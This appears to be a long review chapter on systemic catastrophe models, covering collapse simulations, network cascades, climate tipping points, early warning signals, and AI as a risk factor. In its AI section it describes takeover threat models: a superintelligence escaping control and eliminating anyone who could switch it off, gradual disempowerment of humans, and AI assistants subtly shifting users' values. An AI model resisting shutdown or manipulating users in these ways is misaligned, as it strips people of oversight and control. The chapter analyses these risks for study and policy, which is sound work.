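Nothing in the equations slows the elites until wealth has almost run out. The paper's condition for a stable unequal society can't hold if both classes have the same birth rate. To make an unequal society survive, Motesharrei and colleagues lowered κ to 10 and set birth rates of 6.5% for commoners and 2% for elites, values that satisfy the condition exactly.

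The collapse also depends on the assumption that the children of elites always remain elites. In *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies* (2019), Akhavan and Yorke let some elites become commoners and found that this can prevent collapse. The historical evidence on inequality is also mixed, so HANDY shows one way that inequality could destroy a society but can't show that it does.

Motesharrei and colleagues call the model a tool for thought experiments, but they also write that its unequal scenarios most closely reflect today's world, a claim that is hard to defend. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations* (2024), a later study of the same model, limits the model to societies that had farming but did not yet use fossil fuels.

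### Failures that spread between networks

World3 and HANDY track totals, so they can't show how a failure spreads from one place to another, but a network model can. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in Nature in 2010) models two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them, in which each station depends on one computer and each computer on one station.

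The simulation begins by removing some stations at random, along with their computers. Any station cut off from the main connected group also fails, and so does its computer. Those losses break up the computer network, which disables more stations, and the process repeats until nothing else fails.

Suppose each node has four links on average within its own network. A single random network keeps a main connected group, which shrinks gradually, until about 75% of its nodes are gone. Two interdependent networks fail completely after losing about 39%. Their collapse is abrupt, with the share of working nodes dropping from about 31% to zero at that point. An operator who watched only the share of working stations could easily overestimate the remaining margin.

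Highly connected nodes, or hubs, make a single network more resistant to random failures. When two networks depend on each other, however, a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails. Interdependent networks with a few large hubs are therefore more fragile than those with the same average number of links spread evenly across nodes.

The model has no backup batteries or repair crews, and it pairs nodes at random, while real operators would give a critical station several sources of control. So the 39% is not an estimate for any real grid. Parshani and two colleagues later found that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network. This supports paying for backups even if they cover only part of the system.

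### Interacting climate tipping elements

*Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming* (Wunderling, Donges and colleagues, 2021) models four parts of the climate system: the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the Atlantic overturning circulation and the Amazon rainforest. Each part has an equation with two stable states and a temperature at which it shifts from one to the other. Links between the parts raise or lower the chance of a shift. For example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, but a weaker circulation carries less heat north, which helps preserve Greenland's ice.

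The thresholds and links are uncertain, so the researchers drew them at random from published ranges. They placed Greenland's threshold between 0.8°C and 3.2°C of warming, and the Atlantic circulation's between 3.5°C and 6°C. They also varied an overall interaction strength from 0 to 1, where 1 makes the links about as important as each element's own dynamics. In total, they ran about 3.7 million simulations, which covered different temperatures and the possible directions of two disputed links.

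In 61% of runs, at least one element tipped at or below 2°C of warming. The table shows the results with the interaction strength capped.

| Maximum interaction strength | One element tips | Two or more tip together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 5% |

Weakening the links hardly changes whether anything tips, because that depends on the individual thresholds, but it greatly reduces how often one shift triggers another. Measuring the links better would therefore do the most to help climate scientists determine how likely cascades are.

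In the simulations by Wunderling and colleagues, the stabilising loop between Greenland and the Atlantic circulation tended to protect Greenland, but the links as a whole still made the other three elements tip at lower temperatures. The diagram alone doesn't show whether this loop steadies the whole system, and an earlier, simpler model had suggested that it might.

These percentages are not probabilities, because the researchers gave every value in each range the same weight, and the strongest links may not exist in reality. Some inputs are also dated or disputed. The link strengths come from a 2009 expert survey, and the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* puts the possible threshold for the Atlantic circulation below 2°C. The results also don't describe this century, because each run continues until the system settles, and Greenland alone takes about 4,900 years to tip at 4°C of warming.

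### Four checks on a simulation

**Sensitivity analysis** means changing the uncertain inputs and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The modeller should vary them together, because two small changes can have a larger effect together than either has alone. *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019) did this for HANDY, with both birth rates ranging from 1% to 7%. Some of its estimates of a single parameter's influence were negative, which is impossible for the true values, but the error margins were wide enough to explain this. Readers should therefore look for error margins as well as a ranking of parameters. The modeller should also change the model's structure. Wunderling and colleagues added El Niño as a fifth element, ran about 11 million more simulations, and found that the ice sheets still started most cascades.

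**Fit to data not used in calibration** is a much harder test than fit to data already seen. For example, a modeller could set the parameters using data up to 2000 and then predict 2000 to 2020. The comparisons by Turner and Herrington partly meet this standard, since the basic scenarios date from 1972, but the recalibration by Nebel and colleagues doesn't, because it used the recent data to choose the parameters. The historical record must also be right. In 1998 James Brander and Scott Taylor reproduced a population crash on Rapa Nui with a two-variable model, but *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research has disproved the crash.

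**Comparison with a simpler model** shows whether the extra loops are needed. If a straight trend line predicts the past 30 years as well as World3 does, World3's fit is no evidence for its feedbacks. Badoual and colleagues removed the division between elites and commoners from HANDY and added non-renewable resources. Their version can still collapse, so inequality isn't necessary for collapse in this family of models. Its population stabilizes only after people have used up the non-renewable resources, and only if each worker can extract enough from nature to live on without exceeding what regrowth can support.

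**A run with the disputed loop switched off** and everything else unchanged shows how much of the result comes from that loop. HANDY's runs with and without elites are an example. If the collapse disappears, the remaining question is whether the loop exists and is as strong in reality as in the model. If the collapse remains, people who disagree about the loop can still agree about the danger. Modellers rarely know in advance which loop critics will question, so they should publish their code to let critics run the test themselves.

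### What the results can support

A simulation gives good evidence about which loops matter most when their ranking holds across a wide range of plausible inputs. Simulations can also test policies. In a model by Badoual and colleagues, permanent damage to nature's capacity to regrow always led to population collapse, but the population could survive if that capacity recovered, even after a delay. Late interventions also often prevented extinction. If other models agree, this could be a reason for assessors to prioritize irreversible damage.

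The dates in a simulation are much less reliable than the order of events, such as industrial output falling before food production, so it is better to use the order. Just recalibrating World3 moved its peaks by several years, and new technology or a war could move them much further.

None of these models can give a probability of existential catastrophe. World3 has no equations for nuclear war or for the loss of knowledge that might prevent recovery. HANDY's population can fall to zero, but the model leaves out migration and alternative food sources, so extinction is easier in it than on Earth. To get a probability, an analyst still has to estimate how often the initial shocks occur, how likely the assumed links are to be real, and whether the survivors could rebuild.

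## How AI enters the loops

AI can enter a causal loop diagram as a hazard, if one powerful system escapes human control and sets off a catastrophe. It can also be a stress that strengthens loops among other risk factors, such as distrust and financial fragility. None of the simulations described so far includes AI, so the evidence for both roles consists of arguments, invented scenarios and measurements of individual links.

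### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates these roles. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) abruptly causes an existential catastrophe. In the best-known thought experiment, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources and eliminates anyone who might switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-driven disruptions build up until a final trigger causes the catastrophe.

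Kasirzadeh focuses on three subsystems of the global system. In the economy, AI replaces workers and automates trading, while most of the gains go to people who already have the resources to adapt. In politics, AI makes propaganda cheaper and surveillance easier. Citizens who resist surveillance may provoke the government into more of it, so resistance can be part of an amplifying loop. In the military, AI affects the balance of power between states, and their rivalry then shapes further AI development.

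In her account, a disruption becomes a catastrophe in four steps. It starts with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The error then spreads to other systems that use the model's output. It grows as those systems build on it or feed it back to its source. Finally, the damage passes a threshold and the whole system changes abruptly. An ordinary AI system reaches only part of society, so disruptions from several of them would have to combine and reinforce one another to cause a catastrophe.

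She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% controls more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Years of deepfakes have left people too divided to restore order, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

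Kasirzadeh invented these events and figures for a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate their probability. Some details extend real research. For example, she cites a 2022 experiment in which a company used drug-discovery software to design molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. In her scenario, laboratories with little expertise develop deadlier pathogens, which the experiment didn't attempt. She argues from systems theory that several manageable disruptions can combine into an unmanageable one. She proposes simulations to test this claim but doesn't run any.

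### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to existential catastrophe that requires neither a sudden takeover nor a collapse. It starts with why institutions serve people. Voters and customers can punish institutions that ignore them, and institutions also need people to do the work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff. A culture, too, would die out if it left its members unable to work or raise children.

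This dependence gives the formal controls much of their force. A president who ignores an election result may face a general strike and an army that refuses to fire on protesters. If AI systems ran the factories, generated most of the tax revenue and operated the weapons, the president could ignore the result with much less risk, even if the constitution hadn't changed.

As people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, each loss can reinforce the others. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for rules that favour more automation. AI-generated news and entertainment can make the change seem normal, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue has a reason to adopt those rules. Some remedies move the problem from one area to another. For example, a state that taxes AI and pays everyone an income would protect people from poverty but make them dependent on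 the state.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the shift could begin with teams of people and AI assistants, before people compete with independent machines. If the assistants subtly changed what their users valued, and these teams outcompeted people working alone, important work could drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a similar loop inside government, in which officials delegate decisions to AI because human deliberation is slow, lose the skills they no longer practise, and then have to delegate more because they can't check the results. Both papers make arguments about the future, and neither measures such a shift.

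### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough, makes the main objection. It argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people didn't intend, or leave a small group of people in power. Humans would still own capital after they stopped earning wages, and governments could tax anything AI earned. People with money would still decide which films and ideas sell. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, then agree on how to avoid it. The author guesses that if AI were aligned, extreme concentration of power would be about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of everyone.

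This is a strong objection to the claim that everybody would lose power, but people without capital could still lose it. If income were distributed in proportion to present wealth, the poorest half of adults would receive only about 2% of it. Permanent rule by the elite who kept power would also count as an existential catastrophe.

Defenders of the original claim reply that competition might force even the elite to give up control. Suppose two groups each ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible, but one also requires that people stay in charge. If people need hours to review decisions that an AI makes in seconds, the group without this requirement wins. But the result depends on how much of a disadvantage supervision is and on whether the groups can agree to keep it, which should be easier for a few large companies than for thousands.

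A personal AI adviser for every citizen would help people notice that they were losing influence, but they would still need parties, unions or something similar to act together. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that a corporation's AI systems can share information and follow one strategy, while citizens' advisers would serve millions of people with different goals.

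### Competition and reduced caution

The table grades the evidence for the links in four amplifying loops. "Moderate" means there are direct cases or partial measurements, and "weak" means the support is mainly argument or analogy.

| Loop | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A rival's progress → weaker safety commitments | Moderate |
| | Weaker commitments → less testing before release | Weak |
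| | Faster release → more pressure on rivals | Moderate |
| AI research | More capable AI → more research by AI | Moderate for coding, weak for choosing what to study |
| | More research → more capable AI | Moderate, but returns may fall |
| Bargaining power | More capable AI → less need for workers | Mixed |
| | Less need for workers → less political influence | Weak |
| | Less influence → weaker protection and more replacement | Weak |
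| Shared models | Better model → more users | Moderate |
| | More users → more money to improve the model | Moderate |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that competition makes every kind of AI risk worse because companies release systems before testing them adequately. The best evidence that competition weakens commitments is in the companies' own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

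These rules don't show that either company released a more dangerous model as a result. A company might also decide that pausing alone would achieve nothing if its rivals continued. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers days to assess new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

Rival AI companies have put pressure on each other. Google reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and OpenAI declared its own in December 2025 after Google released Gemini 3. Both declarations were about product quality, so they are evidence that the companies are racing, but not that they have become less cautious.

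The same link can also spread restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Developers have also paused some work after safety incidents, despite competitive pressure. But a promise to admit evaluators doesn't limit how fast anyone builds, and a company that makes no such promise has the same incentives as before.

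### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI improves AI research, that research can produce more capable AI, which can do more research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding system built on its Gemini models, completed this loop in 2025. It made one component of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut total training time by only about 1%.

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though the company used its own models to make the ratings. AI can do a large share of the work without producing a similar gain in speed. If AI did half of a project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would go only twice as fast.

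Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and let *r* be the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* stays above 1. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that 6 months. If *r* is 0.5, the next takes two years and the one after that four.

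Experiments also need chips, which AI researchers can't produce through research alone. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) examined this limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four leading developers for 2014 to 2024. In one of their models, extra researchers can replace computing power, while in the other, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced systems, the two have to increase together. Acceleration through software alone is plausible under the first model and unlikely under the second, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

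### Lost bargaining power and weaker institutions

The evidence that AI is replacing workers is strongest for young people. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Their August 2026 "Canaries" update put employment in this group 19% below that of peers, but reported "No Widespread Displacement" in its title.

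Other studies found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours by 2024. The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption of the American job market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. These results can all be true, because a company can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone, and a national average can hide a fall in one age group. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies may also explain part of the Stanford result.

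The next link, from lower demand for workers to a decline in workers' political influence, rests mainly on an analogy with oil states. A government funded by oil revenue needs its citizens less, and one funded by AI revenue might behave the same way. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains. The optimists described in that review expect AI to change jobs more than it eliminates them, as earlier automation did, in which case governments would still need workers.

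*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a rich country whose citizens receive generous benefits but have little political power. Norway has plenty of oil and is a stable democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. The oil analogy is therefore a better guide to countries whose institutions are already weak.

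How far a government would depend on AI companies is also uncertain. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), AI owners receive about an eighth of output as income under the baseline assumptions. Their share approaches half if they can charge more as automation deepens and AI firms also displace firms that employ people. The tax proposed in *Position* would secure revenue for citizens before this happens, while governments still need citizens' support.

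AI could weaken voting more directly by changing what voters believe. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is good evidence that AI can persuade people who have agreed to take part in a study, but many voters would ignore a political chatbot. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion has made a government less responsive.

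### Shared models and correlated failure

Popular AI models bring in revenue, which pays for improvements that attract more users. This loop doesn't necessarily end in monopoly, because several companies have held the lead and people can run some competing models on their own computers. It matters for systemic risk because it can leave many institutions with the same weakness, a situation researchers call monoculture.

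*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes four levels at which AI can create systemic risk. One widely used model may fail everywhere at once, for example by introducing the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation. Separate models may fail together because they learned from similar data. AI built into large platforms can amplify harmful content through recommendation systems, and AI built into institutions such as the police can entrench old biases.

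Using AI models from several suppliers protects against shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four possible answers, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

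Suppose a hospital uses one model to check another, and each misses 10% of dangerous prescriptions. If their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. If the checker instead missed 60% of the prescriptions the first model missed, 6% would get past both.

The best example of a large failure comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Most organisations recovered within days because staff could repair the machines by hand and use paper in the meantime. If an organisation had replaced those staff with the AI that failed, the same fault would disrupt it for longer. Lost skills would therefore prolong the widespread failures that monoculture makes possible, but nobody has measured by how much.

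### AI in the stabilising loops

AI can also help people notice a threat, respond to it or recover from it. In 2025, the American research agency DARPA held a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 68%. But an attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as someone finds it, while a hospital may take weeks to install a repair. AI's ability to find flaws therefore feeds both an amplifying loop of attacks and a stabilising loop of repairs, and the stabilising loop is often slower.

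AI's benefit is clearer in weather forecasting, where there is no attacker. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues described in 2024, beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of the measures they compared. Earlier warnings give people more time to evacuate or protect crops. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which helps researchers design drugs and vaccines. Clinical trials still take months or years, so even drugs and vaccines that are discovered faster may arrive too late in a fast pandemic.

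AI has already improved administration in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to find poor people who needed cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that this method wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer eligible people than choosing whole areas or occupations would have. A complete register of households would have worked better, but Togo didn't have one.

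Persuasive AI can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A campaign or government could instead instruct a chatbot to argue for false beliefs.

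People can also resist AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues treat society as too passive and include only amplifying feedback. The criticism is largely fair, though Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries and for stabilising feedback that eventually fails. Jedlička points to strikes, regulation and differences between countries. In 2023, Hollywood writers struck for nearly five months and won limits on studios' use of AI. The European Union's worker protections and the Chinese government's control over companies may also make AI spread at different speeds, giving some countries time to learn from others.

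Resistance to AI can also be dangerous. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect extremely powerful AI, whether or not it arrives. People who depend on AI companies and people who have lost work could form hostile political blocs, and their conflict could do more damage than the technology. An assessor should therefore ask whether resistance leads to new rules and compensation or to escalation.

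### Whether accumulated harm is existential

Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that became global. Greater connection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why survivors couldn't rebuild. The world recovered from COVID-19, and engineers can restart a power grid. MISTER would become existential only if something else made the damage permanent, such as an engineered pandemic or a regime that nobody could remove.

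Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version, accumulative AI catastrophic risk, which her argument supports much better. The two risks can differ greatly in size. If accumulated disruption had a 10% chance of causing a global collapse, and survivors had a 5% chance of never recovering, it would add 0.5 percentage points of existential risk. Treating every such collapse as existential would put the figure at 10 points, 20 times too high. Grey and Segerie consider an unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

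The argument for permanence is stronger for gradual disempowerment, because people would lose the means of reversing it. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* describes the general pattern, in which a threat reduces people's ability to respond to it. A criminal gang that takes over a city, for example, bribes the police and frightens witnesses, which makes the gang harder to stop. Cities have recovered from organised crime with help from national governments, but humanity would have no outside government to help it. Responding to a threat involves understanding it, acting on it and cooperating with others, and AI could affect all three. The paper suggests that most existential risks follow this pattern but acknowledges that it has no tight argument for this.

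### Whether the two pathways call for different action

Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risk, including international monitoring of advanced AI, strict development rules and a joint emergency response. For accumulative risk, she prefers a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find. For gradual loss of control, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly places much of the work after a model's release, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

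The European Union's AI Act illustrates the difference. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a reasonable way to find the most capable models, which matter most for decisive risk. But, as Hacker and colleagues argue, it could miss a smaller model that many hospitals or power companies rely on, while including a larger one that few institutions use.

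Some measures help with one pathway but make the other worse. If governments licensed only two or three developers, they could supervise advanced research more easily, but everyone would depend on the same few models and companies. Encouraging many developers would reduce that dependence but add competitors to the race. Other measures help with both. A power grid that staff can run by hand is harder for a hostile AI to hold hostage, and it also recovers faster from an ordinary software failure.

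The pathways also differ in how long people can wait to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until later, since a slow problem will be easier to understand once it appears and better AI could help to solve it. A sudden takeover would not allow this, but even in a disempowerment spiral, the last chance to respond comes well before the worst harm. Waiting therefore makes sense for measures that will remain available, such as retraining workers, but much less for those that depend on citizens' present bargaining power, such as a tax on AI companies or a legal right to appeal to a human official.

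## Testing statistical early warning signals

Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, an effect researchers call critical slowing down. They look for it in records of the system's fluctuations, so they don't need equations for every feedback, as they would for a simulation. The method has worked in a controlled experiment and on some ancient climate shifts, but nobody has yet used it to predict the collapse of a society or of a large part of the climate before it happened.

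### Why recovery slows

In the picture of a ball in a valley, a stress makes the slopes gentler, so the ball rolls back more slowly after each push. The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregressive process:

*next distance from normal = a × present distance from normal + new shock*

The persistence, *a*, is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. Suppose each step is a year and a drought leaves a country's grain stocks 10% below normal. If *a* is 0.5, the shortfall is about 1.3% after three years. If *a* is 0.9, it is still 7.3%, and if *a* is 1, the stocks never recover.

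Slow recovery also makes the fluctuations larger, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. Let *V* be the variance, the average squared distance from normal, and let *s²* be the variance of the shocks. What remains of earlier disturbances contributes *a²V* at each step, and the new shock adds *s²*. While conditions are steady, *V* is the same at every step, so:

*V = a²V + s², which gives V = s² ÷ (1 − a²)*

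| Persistence (*a*) | Share of a shock left after five steps | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 10.26 |

In this model, *a* also equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value and the one before it. A system that is losing resilience should therefore show rises in both variance and autocorrelation. Variance alone is ambiguous because larger shocks also raise it. If *a* stayed at 0.5 but the variance of the shocks quadrupled, *V* would rise from 1.33 to 5.33, almost the same increase as when *a* rises to 0.9.

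In a 2009 review in Nature, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his co-authors proposed that the same signals might appear before tipping points in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. In a 2012 review in Science, they added that a system's structure also matters, since a network of similar, tightly connected parts is more likely to shift all at once.

The best experimental support comes from Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011), who slowly added predatory fish to one American lake and left a nearby lake alone for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) also describes research that found rising autocorrelation before eight ancient climate shifts.

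Results from ordinary monitoring are much less encouraging. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from lakes around the world and found that most indicators did no better than chance.

### How to run the test

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) give a clear example of the procedure in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*. Archaeologists had dated timbers from Pueblo settlements in what is now the southwestern United States, which gave a yearly count of trees felled for building between about AD 500 and 1300. Building activity rose and collapsed several times, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had become slower to return to normal before each collapse.

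They first removed the long-term trend from each period with a smooth curve, using a smoothing width of 30 years. Without this step, a steady rise in building would make neighbouring years similar even if recovery hadn't slowed. Removing too much, however, would also remove the slow fluctuations that the test is meant to detect.

Next they chose a 60-year window, calculated the autocorrelation and standard deviation inside it, moved the window forward one year and repeated the calculation. They left out the collapses themselves. A short window gives noisy estimates. With 60 yearly observations and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.11, so any estimate from 0.28 to 0.72 would be unsurprising. A longer window gives more precise estimates but mixes recent conditions with those of several generations earlier.

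They then used Kendall's tau to measure whether each indicator tended to rise. Tau is +1 if each value is higher than all earlier ones, −1 if each is lower, and near 0 if there is no trend.

The last step was to compare these trends with a null model, which shows what chance alone would produce. Neighbouring 60-year windows share 59 years of data, so a few odd years can create what looks like a long, steady rise. The researchers made 1,000 artificial series for each period, with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations as the real one but in scrambled order, and counted how often tau was higher than in the real data.

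Anyone who runs this test should repeat it with other windows and smoothing widths, as the Pueblo researchers did. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (2012), Lenton, Livina and colleagues compared such choices on six climate records and simulations. They found robust signals before the abrupt warming that ended the last cold spell of the ice age, about 11,700 years ago, but less clear signals before two other ancient shifts.

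### Evidence from past societies

Autocorrelation rose before four of the five Pueblo transitions, and variance rose too. Such a series of rises would occur by chance only an estimated 0.4% of the time (*P* = 0.0038). Maize harvests don't explain the pattern well, because many bad years passed without a collapse.

The exception was the largest transition, in the late 1200s, when the whole farming population left the Four Corners region. Neither indicator had risen consistently beforehand. Because that period was short, the researchers had to use a 20-year window and may have missed the signal. They think it more likely that outside pressures, including a severe change in climate, drove people away. Either way, someone monitoring these indicators would have had no clear warning of the abandonment.

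Sean Downey and colleagues (2016) looked for the same signals in Neolithic Europe, using radiocarbon dates as a rough measure of population. Autocorrelation and variance rose before collapse in seven of nine regions. In the area around Paris, according to IFLScience, warning signs appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, and the population fell about 6,225 years ago. The lead time was about 575 or 75 years, depending on the sign, and a government could do very little with such a vague warning.

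Both studies examined only societies already known to have collapsed, so they can't show how often the signals are false alarms. Selecting such cases can even create the signal. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) simulated systems that weren't approaching a tipping point and selected the simulations that had collapsed by chance. These showed warning signals more often than expected, because a series of random shocks in the same direction looks like slow recovery.

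*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two transformations that took place in the Southwest at the same time, only one of which was an abrupt, tipping-point shift. Variance in settlement size rose before both. Rising variance may therefore indicate that a society is about to change without indicating how severe the change will be.

### The forecast of an Atlantic collapse

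The most disputed application is to the Atlantic overturning circulation, one of the climate tipping elements described earlier as a risk factor. Scientists have measured it continuously only since 2004, and *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that detecting even a decline would take 29 to 67 years of such measurements.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, avoided this problem by using sea surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic from 1870 to 2020. They subtracted twice the global average warming so that the remainder would mostly reflect the circulation. In 50-year windows, both variance and autocorrelation have been above their earlier range since about 1970.

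To estimate a date, they assumed that the circulation was stable until 1924 and has since moved at a steady rate towards a saddle-node bifurcation, a kind of tipping point at which the present stable state disappears. Extrapolating this trend gave a best estimate of 2065 for reaching the tipping point, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

The interval covers random error if the model is right, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. It also depends on how they prepared the data. Subtracting the global warming once instead of twice moves the estimate 58 years later, to 2123, and the interval to 2075–2288. They prefer subtracting it twice because that best matches other estimates of the circulation's strength.

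In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method with different temperature datasets and measures of the circulation, and got tipping dates from 2050 to 8065. Ship crews took few measurements in parts of the ocean in the 19th century, and the way researchers fill those gaps can change the variance. *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication* (2024) likewise calls the model's assumptions implausible or unverifiable, and finds no sign in the short historical record of an imminent collapse.

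Simulated collapses allow a fairer test because the date is known. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, slowly added fresh water to the Atlantic in a detailed climate model until the circulation collapsed. The standard indicators didn't rise consistently beforehand. According to *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023), an earlier version of the study, most 150-year stretches of the simulation, each as long as the real temperature record, gave the wrong tipping date.

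*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) analyses 50,000 simulated series that ended in tipping and finds that the standard indicators had no predictive skill 200 years ahead. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found up to 250 years' warning in another model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

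Because of these problems, some researchers now look for physical signs instead. Van Westen and colleagues propose tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, which is directly linked to the feedback that would drive a collapse. By this measure, they think the circulation is heading towards tipping. Van Westen and Dijkstra's later paper, *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (2026), describes an ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show a slower northward drift since 1993. A jump like that would be much easier to recognise than a change in variance, but the result comes from one simulation that left out the atmosphere's response.

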